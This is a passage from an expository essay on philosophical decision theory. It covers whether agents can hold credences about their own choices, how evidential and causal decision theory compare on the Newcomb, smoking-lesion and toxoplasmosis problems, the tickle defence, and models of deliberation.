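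A second version of the argument does not assume certainty. Before anyone offers a bet, the diner thinks it unlikely that she will order red. When she hears that she could gain 5 by ordering it, she thinks it likely, so the offer has changed the credence it was meant to measure. Rabinowicz replies that this argument, if good, would also rule out credences about next week's dinner, since a large enough bet today would change her mind about what she will order then. Levi, at least, does not want that result. One could avoid it by supposing that the diner forgets the bet as soon as she makes it, so that it gives her no new motive next week. She cannot forget a bet on tonight's wine if she decides on the bet and the wine at the same moment, but then she seems to be making a single decision.

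### Levi's four options

Levi's own argument treats it as one decision. Let white be worth 4 to the diner and red 0, and let someone offer her a bet on white that pays 10 and costs C. She now has four options:

| | Take the bet on white | Decline the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Order white | 14 − C | 4 |
| Order red | −C | 0 |

At any price below 10, her best option is to order white and take the bet. At exactly 10, she does no worse by taking it, provided she orders white. Levi infers that her fair price for the bet is the whole stake. Her betting rate for white is therefore 1, and if that is her credence, she is certain that she will order white. Red is then no longer a serious possibility for her, so by the weak thesis it is no longer an option.

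The same reasoning applies to every choice in which one option is better than another. Whenever the agent has credences for her options, only the rational options are left, and a principle of rational choice has nothing to rule out. Levi thinks that such principles must sometimes rule out an option, so he gives up the credences instead. His conclusion depends on that assumption and on the assumption that credences fix betting rates. He does not claim that having credences for one's options is incoherent in itself.

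Rabinowicz objects that Levi has shown only that the diner is willing to combine the bet with ordering white. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, and also willing just to swerve, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, a bet that costs 10 and pays 10 is bad for a diner who has any doubt that she will order white. Levi answers that this doubt cannot arise, because "order white and take the bet" is one of her options, and an option is something that will happen if she chooses it. In his view, considering the bet by itself means imagining a diner who is predicting her order and no longer deciding it.

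Levi is right that if the diner can choose any of the four cells in the table, her beliefs about what she will do are irrelevant to which cell is best. But then we can't learn anything about those beliefs from the price she would pay, because it would be 10 whether she had no credence in ordering white, a credence of 0.6 or one of 0.99. Levi comes close to conceding this when he writes that such a betting rate does not reveal a degree of belief.

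Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, therefore gives up the premise that credences are betting rates. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop. Nobody would infer from this that he now has no credence about falling asleep. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, draw the same conclusion for any proposition whose probability changes when someone bets on it.

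The betting argument does succeed against a theory that defines credence by choices between gambles. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) traces this kind of theory to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and compares his agent to someone in front of a bank of switches, each of which accepts or declines a gamble. An observer can work out her credences from how she sets the switches. But if he adds a gamble on how she will set one of them, he only attaches a reward to setting it that way, so he learns what she prefers and nothing about what she expects. Act credences therefore have no meaning in this model. Liu and Price easily extend the model to give them meaning by imagining that the agent carries a digital assistant, which estimates her choices from her past behaviour, and that the two together count as one system.

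### Do act credences do any work?

Spohn and Levi have another argument that does not depend on bets. An agent chooses the act she likes best, "be its probability as it may", in Spohn's words. Her choice depends on what each act would lead to and how much she would like that outcome. Even if she has a credence that she will order red, they say, it plays no part in her choice.

James Joyce agrees that it would be a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", and he holds that the probability of an act must not enter into the calculation of its expected utility. But in causal decision theory it can enter indirectly. To work out the causal value of accepting the review, the scholar had to average two conditional credences, weighted by q, and this average is undefined if q does not exist. Hájek makes the general point that a causal theorist needs credences for her acts if she takes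 them to be correlated with dependency hypotheses. The evidentialist does not need these credences in such cases, because q cancels in her calculation.

Levi accepts the consequence and concludes that Newcomb's problem, as usually described, is not a proper decision problem. A typical description gives the probability of each choice given the prediction. Finding the probability of a full box given the choice also requires a probability for each prediction, and together these determine a probability for each choice. For example, with an error rate of 0.01, the earlier calculation by Everitt and colleagues commits the agent to a credence of 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 that she will take one box. An evidentialist can avoid this by starting from the fact that 99% of one-boxers find the million. She can value one-boxing at $990,000 from that figure alone, and it doesn't commit her to any probability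 that she will one-box.

### Jeffrey's theory without act credences

If the strong thesis is true, Jeffrey cannot define P(s | a) as P(s and a) divided by P(a), because P(a) does not exist. Levi concludes that Jeffrey's theory is unacceptable as a logic of decision. Rabinowicz thinks the problem is limited. An agent might have a credence that she will be drunk tomorrow given that she orders a bottle, without having a credence about whether she will order one. One can treat conditional credences as basic and require only that the missing credences could be filled in consistently. EDT then recommends the same acts as before. Levi endorses a theory of this kind, in which the agent weighs consequences by their probability given each option and assigns no probabilities to the options.

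However, much of the structure around the recommendations would disappear. Bolker's theorem derives a probability for every non-empty proposition in the agent's preference ranking, including acts, so one would have to weaken its conditions. The averaging axiom would also fail to give a value to "I accept or I decline". For the scholar in the first version of the story, declining is worth 0 and accepting is worth −11, so the disjunction is worth −11q, where q is her probability of accepting. Without q, she can still see that declining is better, but she can't say how well she expects to do overall.

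An agent with no credences about her own choice would also lack credences about other events she connects with it. Hájek imagines deliberating about whether to go on holiday to Italy or Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence that he will go to Iraq, he can have none that she will worry. Similarly, if he is sure that he will choose the same dinner next Tuesday as tonight, and has no credence about tonight's choice, he has none about next Tuesday's. The question also matters in game theory. In the standard account of correlated equilibrium, where players act on a shared or partly shared signal, each player has prior probabilities for every combination of actions, including her own. Rabinowicz thinks that much of game theory could be done with players who believe only that the others are rational, but he is unsure whether results of this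 kind would still hold.

Hájek thinks these drawbacks outweigh the benefits, and he also finds the arguments weak. Against Levi, he says that a rational agent need not be certain that she is rational, since her evidence rarely justifies that certainty. Even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet know which choice is rational. That is why she is deliberating, and until she finishes, the inferior options remain serious possibilities. Levi's argument also does not cover an agent whose options are equally good. She may toss a fair coin to decide, and should then have a credence of one half in each option.

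People also seem to make judgments of this kind while deciding. The diner thinks she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and more likely to order either than a glass of petrol. Someone torn between job offers from two universities may become more confident that she will accept one when its dean adds $10,000 to the salary, well before she has made up her mind. Hájek adds that some theories of deliberation are largely about tracking such changes, with the agent revising her act credences step by step as one option comes to look better than another.

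### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce defends act credences by explaining where they come from. He distinguishes the act A from the decision to perform it, and supposes that an agent who regards A as under her control is certain that she will do A if she decides to. Her evidence about the act then comes through her evidence about the decision. If she has a credence that she will decide to order red, she must also have a credence that she will order it.

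Joyce takes from the philosopher David Velleman the idea that beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling. If the diner knows that being convinced she will choose red would make her choose it, and likewise for white, then neither belief can be mistaken once she has it. As red comes to look better, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and that confidence is evidence that she will. When she becomes certain, she has made her decision. Forming a belief this way would be wishful thinking in most subjects, but here it is justified because the belief makes itself true.

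Joyce concedes to Spohn that these credences do not justify any act. But he thinks they are needed to explain how acts come about, because they are part of the process that leads from an agent's preferences to her acts. He also concludes that a free agent, while deliberating, may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. He calls this the evidential autonomy thesis and restricts it to acts that she is deciding on now and that depend only on her decision.

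Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi hardly disagree. They read the evidential autonomy thesis as the old slogan in new terms. When Levi says that a deliberating agent cannot predict her choice, he means that she cannot form a credence about it from the usual evidence. When Joyce says that she must predict it, he means that she forms an intention, which he classes as a kind of belief. Joyce could fully accept Ramsey's earlier description of an agent's present act as something she can make true or false, in contrast to things whose truth she is trying to discover.

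In a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) look for the part of the thesis that is worth keeping. (Hájek had renamed it DARC, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) They start from a familiar fact about belief. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you consider whether it is raining rather than examine yourself. Philosophers call this transparency, and Liu and Price follow Richard Moran in extending it to action. If someone asks the diner what she is going to order before she has decided, she looks at the reasons for ordering one wine or the other. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks whether you will have toast this morning, and then whether you expect to order it. While you are still answering the first question, the second only repeats it.

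Liu and Price's proposal also makes the disappearing credences less strange. Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is now pacing the garden. Saying that she is 75% sure would be misleading, and no other figure would be right until she has finished thinking. An agent deciding what to do similarly lacks a credence about what she will choose, though Liu and Price think the reason is deeper. She is taking responsibility for the answer, so she cannot at the same time treat it as a fact to be looked up. The assistant in her pocket can go on predicting her choice, since it isn't responsible for it.

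This explains why it is odd to consult one's own record to find out what one is about to decide. It also explains much of the disagreement, since Hájek is willing to count a stored estimate as a credence even when the agent is not attending to it. But it doesn't settle whether an agent may use a stored estimate in a calculation. A causal theorist who thinks about the review needs some value of q, and her choice depends on that value. If she may ignore her record of accepting, as Joyce allows, she has to say what should replace it.

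### A runner with a poor record

Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and prediction*, argues that easy cases like ordering wine hide the appeal of the strong thesis. She discusses Berislav Marušić's case of someone who has kept about 30% of her exercise resolutions and is wondering whether to train for a marathon. Believing that she will keep this resolution would go against her evidence, but if she doesn't believe it, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

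Vavova compares her with a reliable runner who can take part only if she wins a place in a lottery, where her chance is also 30%. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner shouldn't regard her 30% as the second does, because she can control whether she keeps up the training, while the second can't control the lottery. If she did, she might give up on something she could have done. She shouldn't ignore the figure either, because it is evidence that the training will be hard. She can arrange for help, as a smoker who knows how many people fail to quit can avoid trying alone in a stressful month. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also rejects a complete ban on using self-prediction, but maintains that the standards for a fully rational and strong-willed person keep some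 authority over everyone else.

It is less clear what number the runner should use. Vavova sketches two possibilities. The runner's credence in failing might be lower than the record suggests, or she might accept the figure but hold it less firmly than she would the odds in a lottery. The scholar with a 0.3 chance of writing her review used a simpler method. She treated the 0.3 as a fact about a later self, asked how a solemn resolution would affect it, and chose accordingly. This seems to respect both of Vavova's points, as long as the resolution raises the chance. If it doesn't, calling the review "up to her" does not make the editor any more likely to receive it.

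### Betting on the Past

The first bet was openly about the agent's choice. Ahmed, in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes one that is about the past. Let P be the proposition that the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2. You must take one of two bets, with these payoffs in dollars:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | −10 |

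Bet 1 is better than Bet 2 by 9 in each column. Nothing you do now can change the past, so the dominance argument applies for a causal theorist. If p is your credence in P, the causal value of Bet 1 is 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and that of Bet 2 is p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. The difference is 9 for every p, so whether you can predict your own choice doesn't matter.

Now suppose you are sure of determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together cause everything you do. If you take Bet 1, the past did not cause you to take Bet 2, so P is false and you lose 1. If you take Bet 2, P is true and you win 1. You know this before you choose, so EDT recommends Bet 2.

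Evidential decision theory can favor Bet 2 even if you aren't certain that P matches your choice. Let r be the probability that it does, whichever bet you take. The evidential value of Bet 1 is then 10(1 − r) − r = 10 − 11r, and that of Bet 2 is r − 10(1 − r) = 11r − 10. Bet 2 has the higher value when r is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If r is 0.95, for example, Bet 1 is worth −0.45 and Bet 2 is worth 0.45.

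Spohn's reasoning about the diner can serve the same purpose. He said that a bet on an act you are deciding whether to perform only attaches a reward to the act. If determinism is true, P is true exactly when you take Bet 2, so the two bets in effect pay you $1 for taking Bet 2 and charge you $1 for taking Bet 1. You can see them as a gamble only if you regard P as a fact about the past that is independent of your choice, as the causal theorist does.

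### Replies for the causal theorist

She can take Bet 1 and accept the loss. Lewis holds that if someone had acted differently in a deterministic world, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small breach of the actual laws would have occurred. So if P is false, she would have lost 10 by taking Bet 2, and she has lost only 1 by taking Bet 1. Two-boxers say the same kind of thing about an empty box, and the reply is equally consistent here. It is harder to believe, though, because a few lucky people in Newcomb's problem do take both boxes and find the million, while in Ahmed's case, if determinism is true, nobody has ever won 10 with Bet 1 or lost 10 with Bet 2. The dominance argument relies on both of those outcomes.

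Some causal theorists deny that this is a real decision. They say that if the past has settled which bet you will take, the other bet was never available, and a theory of choice need not cover it. But people who believe in determinism still have to make choices, such as what to eat. If you are certain that the past rules out one of the bets but don't know which, each bet is compatible with everything you believe, which is all that Levi's weak thesis required of an option. The calculation with r at 0.95 also shows that the conflict does not depend on being certain.

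Another option is to amend causal decision theory. Sandgren and Williamson, in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2021), propose that some claims about what would happen are irrelevant to deliberation. A natural example is what Bet 2 would pay in a world whose past guarantees that you take Bet 1. If you set such claims aside, the only remaining payoff is −1 for Bet 1 and 1 for Bet 2, so the amended theory agrees with EDT. But it is hard to specify which claims to set aside. If you exclude every combination of act and state that you are certain will not occur, you will also take one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is infallible, which most causal theorists want to avoid.

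### A seller who predicts her customers

Ahmed's case requires determinism, or something close to it, but the case in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) requires only a moderately good predictor. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 into each box that she expected him to leave. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he cannot randomize his choice in a way that she can't foresee.

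The buyer follows CDT. He knows that the seller expected him to take at most one box, so at least one box contains $3. His credences for the two boxes being full therefore add up to at least 1, which means that he gives at least one box a credence of 0.5 or more. Under CDT, buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 dollars. Declining is worth nothing, so he buys. But the box he buys has only a 0.25 chance of being full, because it is full only if the seller predicted his choice wrongly. He loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25 dollars on average, and he can work this out in advance.

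An evidentialist uses the 0.25 and keeps her money. So does a follower of Levi, whose theory uses the probability that a box is full given that one buys it and needs no credence about whether one will buy it. If the strong thesis were true, a buyer who follows causal decision theory could not do his calculation, because his credences about the boxes depend on how likely he thinks he is to buy each one, and the thesis rules out credences of that kind.

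He can reply, as in the argument about average returns, that the seller has set up the sale so that people who choose well lose money. But in a second version of the case, his own choices also conflict. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can then predict his Tuesday choice as he would predict anyone else's, which even Levi would allow. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He therefore loses money for certain, although he could have kept all of it by refusing both offers.

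The causal theorist can answer that each decision was the best one available at the time. On Monday the buyer could not control what he would do on Tuesday, and he would have bound himself to buy neither box if he could have done so for free. That answer is consistent, but it requires the buyer to accept a forecast on Monday and disregard it on Tuesday, even though the boxes have not changed and he has learned nothing new about the seller.

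## The smoking lesion and the agent who notices her own urge

Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller makes money from people who ignore what their choices are evidence of. Causal theorists have a case in which acting on that evidence looks like a mistake. It goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suggested in the 1950s that smoking might not cause lung cancer, because a gene might dispose people both to smoke and to get the disease. The dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" with Newcomb's problem among the well-known counterexamples to theories like Jeffrey's.

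In the smoking lesion problem, a brain lesion (a gene in earlier versions) causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. The agent would enjoy a cigarette but would much rather not have cancer. Smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT seems to imply that she should abstain. CDT implies that she should smoke, because abstaining can't remove a lesion.

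Everitt and colleagues find this version confusing, because everyone now knows that smoking does cause lung cancer. They prefer the toxoplasmosis problem, which they take from Alex Altair. In it, a parasite makes its hosts ill and attracts them to cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten, and she has to decide whether to pet it.

### Petting the kitten

Being infected is worth −10 and petting the kitten is worth +1, so petting it while infected comes to −9. Half of all people carry the parasite. Infected people pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. By Bayes' theorem,

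P(infected | pet) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and P(infected | abstain) is 0.2. The evidential values are

- des(pet) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- des(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

and the causal values, which use the prior probability of 0.5 for both acts, are

- U(pet) = 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4
- U(abstain) = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

The evidentialist therefore leaves the kitten alone and the causal theorist pets it. EDT recommends abstaining whenever petting raises the probability of infection by more than 0.1, which is the pleasure of petting divided by the disutility of the disease. Petting rates of 0.56 among the infected and 0.44 among the uninfected would be enough.

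Everitt and colleagues side with CDT here, which recommends petting. They favoured one-boxing because of how much utility the agent ends up with, but that test does not obviously support petting. Among 1,000 people, 400 of the 500 petters are infected, and the petters' average utility is −7. Only 100 of the 500 abstainers are infected, and their average is −2. If an evidentialist may cite the wealth of one-boxers as a reason to one-box, she may also cite these results as a reason not to pet.

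A better reason for treating the two cases differently is that they differ in what would happen if everyone made the same choice. The parasite would still infect 500 of the 1,000 people, who as a group would average −4 if they all petted the kitten and −5 if none did. But if everyone took one box, Newcomb's predictor would foresee it and fill nearly every box. An evidentialist may wonder why this should matter to her, since she is choosing only for herself. She can also reply more directly that EDT doesn't really recommend abstaining.

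### The tickle defence

Suppose the parasite affects behaviour only by producing an urge to pet cats. It produces the urge in 80% of infected people, and 20% of healthy people have it anyway. Nearly everyone acts accordingly. An agent who pays attention to how she feels will know whether she has the urge before she decides. Let p be her probability of being infected, given whether she has the urge. Petting is worth −9p + (1 − p) = 1 − 10p, and abstaining is worth −10p.

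| | Pet | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| She feels the urge (p = 0.8) | −7 | −8 |
| She feels no urge (p = 0.2) | −1 | −2 |

Petting is better by exactly 1 in each row, whatever the value of p. The urge is bad news, but she already has that news, and leaving the kitten alone won't change it. The earlier calculation compared −7 with −2, which are in different rows of the table, so in effect it compared a person who has the urge with one who doesn't.

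The urge in this example screens off the act from the infection, meaning that once the agent knows about the urge, her act gives her no further evidence about whether she is infected. EDT and CDT then use the same probabilities and recommend the same act. Philosophers call this the tickle defence of EDT. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the predictor has put the million in the box. If she trusts the tickle, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice.

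Screening off doesn't have to be complete. If petting still raised the probability of infection from 0.75 to 0.82 after the agent had noticed her urge, EDT would recommend petting, because the difference is below 0.1. In Newcomb's problem with the usual amounts, the difference would have to be below 0.001 for EDT to recommend taking both boxes, so a tickle would have to remove far more of the evidence.

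### Eells's version

Many decisions come without a recognisable urge. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always knows her own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge plays the same role as an urge. Others have called a proposition describing those beliefs and desires a metatickle.

Eells started from the idea that a hidden cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out what follows. Let B be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the hidden cause and A the act. If C influences A only by way of B, then

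P(A | B and C) = P(A | B and not-C).

An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires gives B a probability of 1, so conditioning on B changes nothing and P(A | C) = P(A | not-C). Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A). Her act is no longer evidence of the cause, or of anything else it indicated only through the cause. A smoker who knows exactly how much she wants a cigarette and what she thinks of the risks learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting one.

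The argument may have a gap, because the lesion might change how she decides instead of what she wants. For example, it might make her abandon EDT for a more reckless rule. Eells assumed that the agent believes this influence is too small to matter compared with her training and everything else that made her rational.

Jeffrey gave a similar argument that did not mention hidden causes. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and that by then she already knows nearly everything she could learn from her act. This idea also led him to propose that agents should choose only ratifiable options, meaning those that still look best if the agent supposes she has finally decided on them.

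### Agents who do not know themselves

David Lewis accepted part of the defence. In *Causal decision theory* (1981), he argued that the noncausal theory is simpler but does not always give the right answers. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, he granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem. But he thought a theory of choice should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something other than their beliefs and desires may influence what they do, or they may be unable to tell how strong a desire is until they have acted on it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter also objected, in 1983, that agents may lack the self-knowledge that the defence requires. Eells himself said that a decision theory should be applicable to "less sophisticated agents", as Sobel quotes him in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986).

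Huttegger replies that every theory of choice makes demands that ordinary people can't meet. CDT requires an agent to weigh every relevant causal relationship, which may also be too hard for her. He thinks one should compare the two theories at their best and ask separately who can use them. He also borrows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that it is hard to see how someone could act on beliefs she has no access to. If beliefs can be unconscious, then beliefs about beliefs can be too, so the defence does not require her to be able to say what she believes.

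The first of these replies is less convincing in the kitten case. The causal theorist needs to know only that petting doesn't cause infection, while the evidentialist must also know her own desires to reach the same answer.

The evidentialist may also have a reason to avoid this self-knowledge. Suppose she could choose whether to attend to her feelings, and that this choice was no evidence about the parasite. If she attended to them, she would learn that p is 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability and then pet the kitten, which is worth (−7 − 1)/2 = −4 on average. If she ignored them and abstained, the evidential value would be −2. Under EDT she should therefore ignore them, much as she should not look into Newcomb's opaque box. The tickle defence therefore works best when the agent cannot help noticing her urge.

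### Impulse and calculation

Another reply to Lewis requires less of the agent. The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 presumably come from people who picked up the kitten because they felt like it. The evidentialist decides by comparing expected desirabilities, so she may not be typical of that group.

Suppose the parasite changes what people feel like doing but has no effect on their calculations or on how much they value petting a cat. Infected and healthy people who choose by calculation will then pet the kitten equally often. The evidentialist should think she has a 0.5 chance of being infected whichever act she chooses, so petting has a value of −4 and abstaining has a value of −5. These are the causal values, and to reach them she only had to know how she was making up her mind, not whether she had an urge.

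This reasoning also supports itself. If all the people who calculate petted, petting would be no sign of infection among them, and nobody would have a reason to stop. If they all used the original figures instead, they would all abstain, infected or not. Abstaining would then be no sign of health, and anyone who realised this would have a reason to pet.

The reply fails if the parasite affects deliberation too. Suppose it makes arguments for petting more persuasive, so that 60% of infected calculators and 40% of healthy ones end up petting. Petting is then worth −5 and abstaining −4, so EDT again recommends abstaining. A participant in the online discussion *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* says that the question is ill defined if the lesion affects the ability to reason, because the agent may be unable to carry out some strategies. That seems too strong, because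 a parasite that makes a conclusion somewhat more likely leaves both acts open to her, and she still has to choose. She needs evidence about people who think as carefully as she does, which the original statistics don't provide.

### Deliberation as a series of revisions

Eells's argument assumes that the agent knows her beliefs and desires when she acts, but these may change while she thinks. Eells later described deliberation as a repeated process. As Sobel recounts it, the agent calculates the desirability of each act and begins to lean towards one. She treats this leaning as new evidence, recalculates the desirabilities and adjusts her leaning, and continues until nothing changes.

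This description makes sense only if she has act credences while she deliberates. Levi denied that agents do, but Huttegger sets that dispute aside and assumes that she does. In the loop, her act credences affect her beliefs about the world, those beliefs affect the values of the acts, and those values affect her act credences.

Brian Skyrms modeled the loop mathematically. His first assumption, which Huttegger calls Skyrms' law of motion, is that the agent's credence in an act rises while that act has the higher evidential value and falls while it has the lower one. If her conditional probabilities never change, then in the case of the kitten, abstaining stays better by 5, and she becomes ever more certain that she will abstain.

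Eells would not accept fixed conditional probabilities, because on his account the agent learns about herself as she deliberates and her act becomes weaker evidence. Skyrms tried to capture this with a second assumption, that the gap between P(infected | pet) and P(infected | abstain) shrinks continuously to zero as the agent becomes certain which act she will perform.

Skyrms showed that an agent of this kind can get stuck. Let q be her credence that she will pet the kitten, and suppose that the gap is 2.4q(1 − q). This is zero when q is 0 or 1, and 0.6 when she is undecided at q = 0.5, which matches the original figures. If she starts undecided, the gap is well above 0.1, so abstaining looks better and q falls. The gap then shrinks until it reaches 0.1 at a q of about 0.044, where the two acts are equally good. If q fell any further, petting would look better and q would rise again. Deliberation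 therefore ends with her about 96% sure that she will abstain. Skyrms described an agent in the corresponding state in Newcomb's problem as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up certain that she will pet only if she started more than 96% sure of it.

This is a problem for Eells, because under CDT she should definitely pet the kitten. In 1984 he replied by adding an urgency to act, which would make the agent avoid indecision. Huttegger objects that whether someone hesitates or rushes is not part of her preferences as EDT represents them, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. Huttegger adds that it isn't clear urgency would push her towards taking two boxes instead of one.

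### Huttegger's reconciliation

Huttegger keeps the law of motion and replaces the second assumption. He thinks Skyrms was wrong to tie the loss of evidence to certainty about the act. An agent can learn everything about her own attitudes and still be undecided, or be nearly certain what she will do before she has finished examining them. In Huttegger's model, the two conditional probabilities therefore move towards each other as deliberation goes on, whatever the act credence is, and stay equal once they meet.

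A simplified version with the kitten shows the effect. Suppose each round of reflection halves the gap and changes q by 0.04 times the current advantage of petting, which is 1 minus ten times the gap. The agent starts at q = 0.5.

| Round | Gap | Advantage of petting | q after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −5 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
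| 5 | 0.0375 | 0.625 | 0.235 |

She leans towards abstaining at first, but from the fourth round she moves towards petting. The advantage of petting approaches its causal advantage of 1, and about twenty rounds later she is certain she will pet.

Huttegger's own model is continuous and concerns Newcomb's problem. He shows that an evidentialist who starts almost anywhere ends up certain that she will take both boxes. The exact speeds do not matter, as long as her act gradually stops being evidence about the box and nothing else affects the process. On this model, Skyrms's agent gets stuck because she stops deliberating when the two acts have equal value, even though her act is still evidence about the box. Huttegger sees no reason why a careful agent should stop there, since she might learn something from more reflection. If she learns even a little more about herself, her act becomes weaker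 evidence, two-boxing has the higher value and she starts deliberating again.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the gap closes. Once her acts are no longer evidence about the lesion, EDT uses the same probabilities for both acts and must recommend the dominant one. The model shows that an agent can reach that choice by ordinary steps even if she starts out leaning toward the other act, but it doesn't show that her evidence justifies those steps.

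### When the evidence does not go away

Huttegger admits that deliberation won't always bring EDT and CDT into agreement. It may cycle without producing new information, or the agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover by thinking. He says that an agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule that she endorses. If her acts are still evidence after she has learned everything she can about her own attitudes, then she believes that something else is influencing her, and she regards herself partly as an outside observer would. He doesn't call such a belief irrational, but he thinks that it puts her in an awkward position and that EDT and CDT conflict only for agents in that position.

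A causal theorist can be in the same position. She still takes both boxes, because she uses unconditional probabilities. But Huttegger remarks that she too must believe hidden factors are affecting her choice. She may then be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

The agent can change her choice before the evidence disappears completely. In the table above, three halvings reduced the gap enough. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the gap starts at 0.98 and takes ten halvings to fall below 0.001. An agent with moderately good self-knowledge might therefore pet the kitten and still take one box.

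Another difficulty, which Sobel raises, is that even if the agent's acts stop being evidence, she may have reached the wrong beliefs on the way. In his Popcorn Problem, a man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He is also nearly sure that the screen flashes a subliminal signal when and only when there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby only if the signal influences him. Going would therefore be a strong sign that there is popcorn.

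Sobel gives no figures, but suppose that going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, and that staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. The man gives popcorn a probability of 0.05 overall, 0.9 if he goes and 0.02 if he stays. EDT gives going a value of 8 and staying a value of −0.04, while CDT gives them values of −9 and −0.1. As the evidentialist deliberates, he becomes surer that he will go, and so surer that there is popcorn. Eventually he may give popcorn a probability of 0.9 whether he goes or stays, although nothing has happened in the lobby. Going still looks best to him, and at those probabilities CDT would also favor going.

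In Newcomb's problem and the case of the kitten, this can't affect the choice, because one act is better by the same amount whatever the agent believes about the hidden state. In the Popcorn Problem neither act dominates, so her final beliefs can affect her choice. Khan shows that Huttegger's method also has difficulties in Death in Damascus, another problem without a dominant act.

The reply about impulse and calculation is more useful here. If the man goes because he has compared expected values, the signal did not cause him to go, so the fact that he goes is not evidence of popcorn. He should keep his original probability of 0.05 and stay in his seat. But Sobel also describes a version in which the manager reliably predicts which customers will come and stocks popcorn for them. The manager may have foreseen the man's calculation too, in which case the reply no longer helps.

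### Does the evidentialist now take two boxes?

Eells was happy to conclude that she does. He wanted to show that EDT, properly applied, gives the answers causal theorists consider correct without any causal notions in its formula. Ahmed is also an evidentialist, but he rejects the metatickle argument and takes one box.

An evidentialist who accepts Eells's conclusion can no longer ask causal theorists why they aren't rich. She avoids EDT's embarrassing answer about the kitten, but she also gives up one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which was EDT's most profitable answer.

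She may not have to make that trade, because self-knowledge need not screen off equally well in the two problems. In Newcomb's problem, how well it does so depends on how the predictor works. If he relied only on her school reports and she has read them, she knows everything he knew, so her choice adds no evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. But if he simulated her whole deliberation, including any attention she pays to her own urges, she can't have comparable information until she finishes deliberating. The predictor has taken into account whether she will resist feeling drawn to one box, and she can't learn that just by noticing the feeling.

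An evidentialist can therefore consistently pet the kitten and take one box. To defend taking one box against Huttegger, she has to accept that a predictor may know something about her decision that she can't find out by reflection. This is easy to believe if the predictor has been right about thousands of people, many of whom also thought hard about what they wanted.

In Ahmed's bet on the past, learning about your own beliefs and desires makes no difference as long as both bets remain open to you. If determinism is true, Bet 2 is sure to win and Bet 1 is sure to lose. So even an evidentialist who has followed Eells and taken both boxes should take Bet 2.

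## Experiments on people whose acts reveal something about them

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky put real people in situations like the imaginary ones above. They tested whether people will choose an act because it is a sign of something good, even when the act does nothing to cause it.

### Cold water and the heart

Their first experiment had 38 undergraduate participants. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students believed it was about the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". Each held a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water for as long as they could stand it, then did so again after vigorous exercise.

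Before the second trial, the students heard that there are two types of heart, and that people with one type have more illnesses and die younger. Half of them heard that people with the healthier heart tolerate cold water better after exercise, and the other half heard the opposite. Each group's tolerance changed in the direction it believed to be the healthy one. Exercise itself might affect tolerance, but it would do so equally in both groups, which differed only in what they believed tolerating the water longer was a sign of.

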